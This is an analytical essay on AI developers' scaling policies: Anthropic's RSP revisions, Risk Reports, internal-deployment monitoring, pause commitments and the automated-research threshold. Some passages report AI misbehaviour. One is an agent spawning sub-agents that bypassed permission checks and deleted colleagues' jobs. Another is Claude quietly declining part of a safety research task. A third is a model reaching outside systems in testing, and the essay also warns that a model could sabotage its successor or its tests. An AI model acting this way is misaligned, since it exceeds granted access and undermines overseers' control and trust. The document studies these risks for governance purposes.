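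Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. But the average was about 2,660 exchanges per person, so many contractors had repeated contact even if each conversation was brief, which weakens the argument from short conversations. Mowshowitz also doubts that short contact is harmless, since somebody stuck on one step may need only one answer. The search of the transcripts is better evidence, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised dangerous requests that users may have tried to disguise.

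In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low". The gap was still open at the time. In August the company revised its February rating to "low" and explained that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. It had tested the filters and argued carefully about how hard they were to break, but had not checked that they were running everywhere. Anthropic now believes that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

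The August report also raised the rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported the old rating. The labels do not have precise definitions, and Anthropic itself has mixed them up. For about two weeks in June, the summary of the Fable 5 system card gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low". The description of the filter gap is therefore much more informative than the change of label.

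### Models that never reach the public gate

A company can use a model internally for a long time before deciding whether to release it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During internal use, a model can write the company's code, run experiments and handle sensitive systems. If the model is misaligned, it could interfere with the training of its successor or with the tests meant to detect the problem, and filters on the public product would not prevent this.

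Some models never come up for public release. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic did not intend to release an internal model that was apparently more powerful than Mythos. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better at many of the company's own tasks, but it has not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a public launch.

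Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before letting staff use it, and started with a limited group in areas with better controls. But the review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved. Most of the evidence came from earlier snapshots of the model because training was still under way. Mowshowitz welcomed the review but questioned leaving the longer one until public release, since internal use may be more dangerous and could deserve the closer examination. A full review before internal use is difficult in practice because internal use itself produces some of the best evidence about how a model behaves. Starting with a small, well-monitored group is a reasonable way around this, provided the company waits for the results before expanding access.

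Version 3.4 of the RSP covers internal models mainly through reporting. A Risk Report must include any internal model that Anthropic finds could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already covered. Models that carry out large-scale research entirely on their own always count. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has analysed publicly. Later Risk Reports must consider whether decisions to deploy such models between reports still seem reasonable.

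The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that finding, not when staff first use the model. If Anthropic uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, the analysis is due before the announcement only if the company reaches its finding within the first 12 days. Staff can use the model throughout, so the required analysis does not delay internal deployment. The RSO must still approve relevant deployment decisions, but the policy does not list separate conditions that a model must meet before staff can use it.

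Much therefore depends on monitoring. In August, Anthropic described using older Claude models to read records of internal use after the fact. This review covered all the extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, a quarter of the potentially consequential actions taken through common coding tools, and 0.2 per cent of other traffic that showed signs of tool use. Later stages narrowed the results to about 50 cases a week for people to read. According to the cybersecurity commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent.

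Some activity was not monitored. An employee whose AI use was not recorded gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs disappeared. It thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic later extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents and added controls to stop employees from accidentally running them with weaker protections.

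OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company delaying work over safety, and the delay came during training, before the company had to decide on a release. The new monitoring also added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, Constantin reported.

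In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of this kind. That would add an internal check during training, but OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal and was still writing the framework. In 2025, Google DeepMind had similarly extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

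OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out protections for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When staff start to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. At public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research work, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

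A fast stop limits the damage only after a person or program has noticed a problem. In one Anthropic experiment, staff took three days to discover that Claude had been declining part of a safety research task. On the feedback platforms, the filters were off for eleven months. Compared with these delays, the difference between stopping a model in 35 seconds and in an hour will often be small, although it could matter a great deal if the model is in the middle of an attack.

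### When the rule and the judgement differ

On 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it released Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and it now covers models that can replace scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The revision may well describe the danger better, and the board had to approve it. But the chief executive and the RSO both decide on releases and propose changes to the policy, so the people who want to launch a model can also propose changing the threshold that applies to it.

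Mowshowitz takes these policies "seriously" but no longer "literally". He expects a company to rewrite a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects the company to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, even if it stays under all of them. Mythos Preview fits the second prediction well. He still wants companies to honour a threshold even when they believe it should not count, because a company in a hurry will always have reasons for an exception.

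The record supports a narrower version of Mengesha's claim that these policies are strong at local gating. They have given companies a deadline for finishing safeguards, and the burden-of-proof rule made that deadline effective for Claude Opus 4 when the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's policy also identifies two people who must answer for a release. Because Anthropic had published its February rating, it had a specific error to correct in August, whereas a company that had published nothing could have fixed the filters quietly. But release controls cover only the access routes that someone has remembered to include, and for eleven months Anthropic's did not cover 50,000 contractors.

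## Choosing how binding the commitments should be

A model may reach a threshold before its safeguards are ready, so a company has to decide in advance how strictly to bind itself. A firm commitment requires it to stop until the safeguards work. Discretion lets its executives weigh the risks and benefits at the time, perhaps with a duty to explain their decision. A company can also make its commitment depend on its rivals, so that it must stop only if they are equally careful or are too far behind to take its place.

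A firm commitment helps most when executives badly want an exception, since they can usually find reasons to make one. But its writers have to guess, sometimes years ahead, which protections will be possible and what other companies will do. Anthropic began with something close to a firm commitment in 2023. Since February 2026 it has relied mainly on discretion, with a few commitments that depend on what rivals do.

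### The promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic wrote that following its safety levels "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

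Anthropic's policy always included an exception to its restrictions, and that exception widened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces it back to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. From October 2024, a footnote covered a much more ordinary situation. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including that from its own models, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

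Anthropic could also try other measures before stopping completely. Under version 2.2 of its policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. These could include blocking certain answers, sending questions on one subject to a weaker model, or moving the weights to an isolated network. If that failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would not train an equally capable or stronger model until the required security was in place. The company promised to warn staff that such pauses could happen and to rehearse them.

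How binding the commitments were depended on how easily Anthropic could amend the policy. The amendment that produced version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the company first needed it. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the standard no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal the model weights, who had or could request access to the systems that handle them.

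Strict rules make small lapses visible. After its first year under the RSP, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. If the policy had only required testing at a sensible pace, no one could have identified a three-day delay. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models much less safe, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

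### Plans, recommendations and goals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
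| Novel weapons | Apply protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded, expert teams, probably with security against theft by states |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the level of risk | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
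| Automated research | Research into better security, central records of AI development, alignment assessments, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, and externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument that covers users backed by the most capable states, insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

The two columns are similar for known weapons, where Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation, but differ widely for automated research, where it writes that it cannot guarantee safety alone. For a model that dramatically sped up AI progress, the old policy required at least security against theft by states, which the new policy only recommends.

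Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It changed the starting point for future protections. Anthropic used to start from a high level and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters a great deal when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the strict requirement still applied in that case under the old policy and usually does not under the new one.

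Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even its own plan. In April, Anthropic added a sentence to version 3.1 clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company has that freedom, but cloud providers and governments cannot plan on a pause because they cannot know when Anthropic will choose one.

To keep up the pressure on its own staff, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its own progress. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty combined. Another is to propose a "regulatory ladder", a set of laws that become stricter as the risk rises. Anthropic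 can change the goals, but says it will try not to make them easier just because it has failed to reach them.

By 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching its "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than getting results from it, so the first goal was a weak test. Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects, which will be better tests.

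Under the old arrangement, missing the ASL-3 requirements would have delayed a launch, so everyone with an interest in the launch had a reason to help meet them. Missing a Roadmap goal embarrasses the company, and Mowshowitz doubts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the fear of looking bad will be as strong an incentive. But a team can plan for a goal it has some chance of reaching, whereas the old ASL-4 requirements were largely undefined and perhaps impossible to meet. The Roadmap could plausibly get more done than the old arrangement in ordinary months, but much less when safety conflicts with a launch.

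### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 has an appendix of commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will also delay until it matches or exceeds their overall level of protection.

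Under the remaining commitment, which does not involve a delay, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match a competitor that adopts a significantly better protection, if Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. Williams and Freund like this clause because it encourages companies to improve on one another, and they want other companies to adopt it.

Neither of the two commitments to delay applies in the situation that people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Each also requires good evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether a scenario applies. A single secretive competitor could be enough to prevent both commitments from taking effect.

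Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, presented these clauses as a commitment to match or exceed competitors if all of them are transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz replied that "reality does not grade on a curve" and that matching the least responsible major rival would be no comfort. His objection is a little unfair to the text, since Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of its rivals, but it is fair for the higher thresholds, where the company's own plan consists largely of research and reporting.

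Such clauses rely on marginal risk, the danger that one company's models add to what others already pose. Suppose four companies each sell a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, and any one of the models would be enough. If one company withdraws its model, attackers will use another. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, although the public is in as much danger as if only one company sold such a model. This is why Anthropic's first policy left competitors' models out of its baseline.

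Version 3.0 allows the marginal-risk argument but adds requirements for using it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give their approval. This is a real check, but both will be relying on a comparison written by Anthropic's own staff, about competitors' models that neither the staff nor the Trust can inspect.

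OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies already took rivals' conduct into account before Anthropic rewrote its own. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. The company described certain measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

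OpenAI's clause is easier for outsiders to check, because a rival has to act first and OpenAI has to announce its response. Its weak point is the test of overall risk. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, almost any relaxation will seem to add little risk, as in the case of the four companies, and staying somewhat safer than the most careless developer may not be hard. Anthropic's old footnote resembled OpenAI's clause. Anthropic's current policy is closer to Google's, but gives much more detail about when the company would hold itself to the higher standard.

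### The case for giving up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that safety is a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on all frontier developers together. If a careful company stops to finish its safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. Kaplan said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" if competitors were advancing quickly.

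Anthropic adds that three of its expectations from 2023 had failed. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would provide clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies, but the evidence was ambiguous. Even a large laboratory trial on biological risk was inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. The highest levels of protection might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and considers it "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

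Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, considers the old promise impractical. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he also objects more generally to binding commitments in a field where nobody knows enough to choose them well. Karnofsky has written down circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause, but he does not think Anthropic should slow down merely because it cannot prevent the theft of its model weights, even if a model dramatically accelerates AI research.

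Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it might have pushed others to deal with the collective problem. They do not expect the same effect from a Risk Report that describes the danger as unacceptable but justifies a launch anyway. Anthropic's experience with biology is some evidence against their view. If a company pauses because it cannot show that its model is safe, but admits that it cannot show the model is dangerous either, governments have little to act on. A pause after a clear and frightening result would be more persuasive, though a company might not get such a result until very late.

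According to the collective-action argument, only rules for the whole industry can keep the risk low, so Anthropic should be campaigning hard for them. Williams and Freund find that its efforts fall short of what its own argument requires, though they acknowledge that the politics are difficult. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues more sharply that if incentives are forcing Anthropic to abandon things that are good for human survival, its leaders should be shouting about it, and its chief executive should stop treating a pause as not worth considering.

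### A pause that never came

Anthropic foresaw that a firm rule could paralyze it, but its published history of the RSP includes no case in which the rule stopped the company while competitors moved ahead. When Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it kept those words in the July version. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready for their first launch, and the company considers the burden they imposed reasonable. OpenAI interrupted a training run in 2026 after an incident in testing, not because of an unmet promise.

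This is weaker evidence for firm rules than it first appears, because Anthropic changed its rules before they could paralyse it. It amended its security standard just before the standard applied, and it withdrew the pause commitment before any model triggered it. After the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger suggested there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause at some point, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's probability was about zero.

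Anthropic came closest to a trigger on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of the RSP. At the time, the RSP had a threshold for models that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models. It would not have required a pause. The rule still led to useful work, because Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even without finding that the rule applied.

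A higher threshold posed a greater problem. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress would have required protection against theft by states, and Anthropic did not have that protection. When Anthropic dropped the old rule, its leadership thought there was a reasonable probability of crossing such a threshold within two years. Under that rule, the company would then have had to stop, find an interim measure that gave the same assurance, or invoke the exception that applied when rivals were careless. The forecast was plausible, but the problem had not yet occurred.

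The old rule may also have done harm without stopping anything. Declaring a threshold crossed could have been extremely expensive, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the justifications for the change. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, likewise thinks the original approach distorted incentives and people's judgement of the evidence. All three support the new policy, but this is awkward for a company's defenders to admit, because readers of the old assessments had assumed that the threat of a pause made the assessments more careful.

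Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public risk reporting, but he worried that a flexible policy without thresholds that could halt development might let risk rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many critics of the change do not want the old rule back. Habryka calls it obviously unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to keep a harmful promise just because it made one. These critics argue that people relied on the promise, that Anthropic benefited from their reliance, and that it should now accept the consequences.

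People disagree about what Anthropic had promised because the policy differed from what employees said about it. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and from 2024 it had the broader exception for careless rivals. Williams and Freund therefore consider the old commitments conditional in principle, but they add that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and that some told him it was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Hubinger answered that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since maintained that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

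Thomas concedes much of this. He thinks the wording of the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were, and he includes himself among those who, in hindsight, acted poorly. He also reports that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Four months later, in version 2.2, Anthropic still presented the old promise as a public commitment. Companies often discuss changes they never make, so this does not show bad faith, but outsiders relying on the promise would have wanted to know that its replacement was under discussion.

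Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about voluntary measures. He saw the commitments as a trial of rules that governments might later adopt, and thought it better to find their flaws before they became law.

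Mowshowitz also argues that the change was larger than Anthropic's defenders acknowledge. The old exception applied only once another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic can now be the first to cross one without the recommended protections. The texts support his argument, though Anthropic must still delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors.

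He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to use it, since rewriting the rules just before a launch damages trust more. But he no longer accepts the word "commitment" for what remains, and suggests "intending" instead. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at serious cost.

Williams and Freund also reacted negatively to the rewrite at first, but later came to support it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and invoked the exception when necessary, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They prefer the third option because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify a launch under the new policy, so the temptation remains, but it now has to make the argument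 in a published report and sometimes needs the Trust's approval.

They also think Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly by promising minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or by requiring the board's approval for every model above a certain capability. It would be sensible to make these promises firm because they would burden the company relatively little, they do not depend on what rivals do, and an outsider could check them. Version 2.2 had contained something similar, an estimate that ASL-3 security would take 5 to 10 per cent of the company's employees.

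### When a strict rule is worth its cost

A calculation with invented figures helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm. The tests flag 90 per cent of dangerous models and mistakenly flag 20 per cent of safe ones. A pause prevents the harm from a dangerous model but does 10 units of harm itself.

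Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the tests flag 90 of them along with 180 of the 900 safe models. A company with a firm rule pauses all 270 flagged models and loses 2,700 units by doing so. The 10 dangerous models that its tests missed cause another 1,000 units of harm, so its expected loss is 3.7 units per model. Two-thirds of its pauses are unnecessary, which would make the rule very unpopular inside the company.

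Suppose a company with discretion acts on half of the true alarms and a fifth of the false ones. Its executives are better than chance at telling the two apart, but they want to launch. They pause 81 times, which loses 810 units, and release 55 dangerous models, which do 5,500 units of harm. The expected loss is 6.31 units per model. They would have to act on about 82 per cent of the true alarms, while still ignoring four-fifths of the false ones, to do as well as the firm rule.

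The result changes if a rival might cause the same harm anyway when the company holds back a dangerous model. If the probability of this is *r*, the firm rule loses 3.7 + 9*r*, because it holds back 90 dangerous models in every 1,000, and discretion loses 6.31 + 4.5*r*. The rule is better until *r* reaches 0.58, above which the company does better to keep its discretion.

A company could also follow the rule only when no rival would cause the harm. If it always knew whether a rival would, it would lose 3.7 when its pause could help. When a rival would cause the harm anyway, it would skip the pause and lose 10. Its average loss would be 3.7 + 6.3*r*.

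| Expected loss per model | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm rule | 3.70 | 8.20 | 12.70 |
| Discretion | 6.31 | 8.56 | 10.81 |
| Rule that depends on rivals, with perfect knowledge | 3.70 | 6.85 | 10.00 |

With perfect knowledge, the commitment that depends on rivals is never worse than either alternative. Real companies know little about one another, so it matters what a company does by default when it lacks evidence. Suppose no rival would cause the harm, but the company has clear evidence of this only a fifth of the time. If it pauses unless it has evidence of a careless rival, as under Anthropic's old exception, it loses 3.7. If it pauses only when it has clear evidence that a pause would help, and otherwise uses its discretion, it loses about 5.8. The second default removes most of the rule's benefit, even though the commitment depends on rivals in both cases.

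The model holds *r* fixed, but a pause might lower it by alarming governments or shaming competitors, or raise it by giving competitors a chance to attract the paused company's customers and staff. The model also leaves out any good a careful company does by staying at the frontier, which is central to Anthropic's case, and the extra harm when two companies release dangerous models instead of one. It includes no value for trust or for other organisations' ability to plan around a promise, which would matter for any shared crisis plan.

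The model also favours the firm rule by assuming that the tests work equally well under every policy. If a burdensome rule makes people reluctant to flag an AI model, the tests will catch fewer dangerous ones. If false alarms stay the same and the share of dangerous models flagged falls from 90 to 61 per cent, the rule loses its whole advantage at *r* = 0. On these figures, the pressure that Anthropic's staff describe would have to be strong, but not impossibly strong, to make discretion better.

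The company also has some control over how much it loses by pausing. If the loss falls from 10 to 1, because the safeguards are nearly finished when the alarm comes, the firm rule is better until *r* is about 0.96. Anthropic has working safeguards against known biological weapons and considers their cost reasonable, so it would lose little by making a firm promise there, even if most of its rivals were careless. A pause over security against the most capable states might last for years, so a company that promised one would need to be fairly confident that its rivals would stop too.

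## When a threshold is reached: automated AI research at Anthropic in 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its plan for this threshold falls well short of what the company recommends to the industry, so the announcement was the first real test of the more flexible policy it had adopted in February.

Automated AI research harms nobody directly, but Anthropic has a threshold for it because AI systems that do the work of AI researchers could bring on all the other dangers in the policy before anyone had prepared for them. The company has similar worries about automated research in energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it assesses only AI research, where models are probably strongest and their abilities are easier to measure. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs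 and builds its own successor. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that it had not reached that point but that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

### The staff test and the pace test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two tests for automated research, and meeting either one is enough to reach the threshold. The staff test is whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times the cost. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to meeting this test.

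The pace test requires that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or that Anthropic expects it to. The company compares the pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

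Doubling the pace means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Because progress multiplies, this takes much more than twice the usual yearly growth. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. A company that multiplied its effective compute by 18 in a year would have raised its pace by only about a third.

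Algorithms would probably have to supply most of the difference, because a company cannot easily buy chips twice as fast. If computing power still triples, reaching 81 takes algorithms 27 times as efficient, or three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, extends this reasoning to research labour in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling that progress with the same computing power then takes nine times the labour.

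Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when progress is fast. Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. These figures are rough, but they show why the policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling every researcher's speed would speed up overall progress by only about 20 per cent.

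### Three definitions in five months

Anthropic wrote three versions of the pace test between February and July. The February version used the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic revised the test in April and said that some of the changes were substantive, but that they were meant to reflect what it had intended all along.

The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, perhaps because good ideas had become scarce, and that AI tools kept it at ninefold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the company makes two years' worth of threefold progress in one year, so AI has doubled the pace, but the company is moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might just continue. It wanted the threshold to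 capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and it admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The July definition suits a threshold about runaway progress, but it leaves out a danger that doesn't depend on speed. The company in the example relies on AI for half its progress, so its staff may understand less of what their systems do, and a misaligned model would have many chances to interfere with its successor. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers some of this, and Anthropic later warned investors that it might lose visibility into some of its own processes as it handed more work to Claude. Measuring how much research AI does unsupervised would address this danger more directly than measuring the pace of progress.

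The July version took effect a week before the cut-off date for the company's August Risk Report. There is no sign that this timing changed the outcome, though it looks awkward after the late change to the security standard in 2025. Anthropic said it was still below the threshold in August because the acceleration had not reached a factor of two.

### From a staff survey to 1.97

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In one place, Anthropic had counted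 a missing response as a negative one.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked a large acceleration of research before that point. This was the more important criticism, because the threshold was eventually met through acceleration while full automation still seemed distant. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

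In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Neither figure measures progress, since a company can produce far more code without improving its models any faster.

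In its August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests were saturated, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out. The company estimated that its early indicators implied an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". It thought the 2025 speed-up probably had causes other than its models, but that the models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

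*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less reassuring private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which saw the private report, calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

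METR was right about the wording. On the policy's example baseline, a factor of 1.97 gives about 76 times the effective compute in a year, against 81 for a full doubling, and no available measurement could reliably distinguish the two. Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but it gave readers the impression that the threshold was comfortably far away. The extra sentence would have helped readers a lot in judging the risk, with little benefit to competitors.

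METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The two organisations disagreed mainly about how much doubt Anthropic should have expressed, and less about the facts.

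Anthropic's policy did not require it to let METR check the August report. The policy requires outside review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be under the threshold, nobody outside the company has to check that judgment. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review even when the policy does not require one, but Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not done so for this report. METR saw the private figures because Anthropic had given it access for a broader investigation.

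### The October assessment

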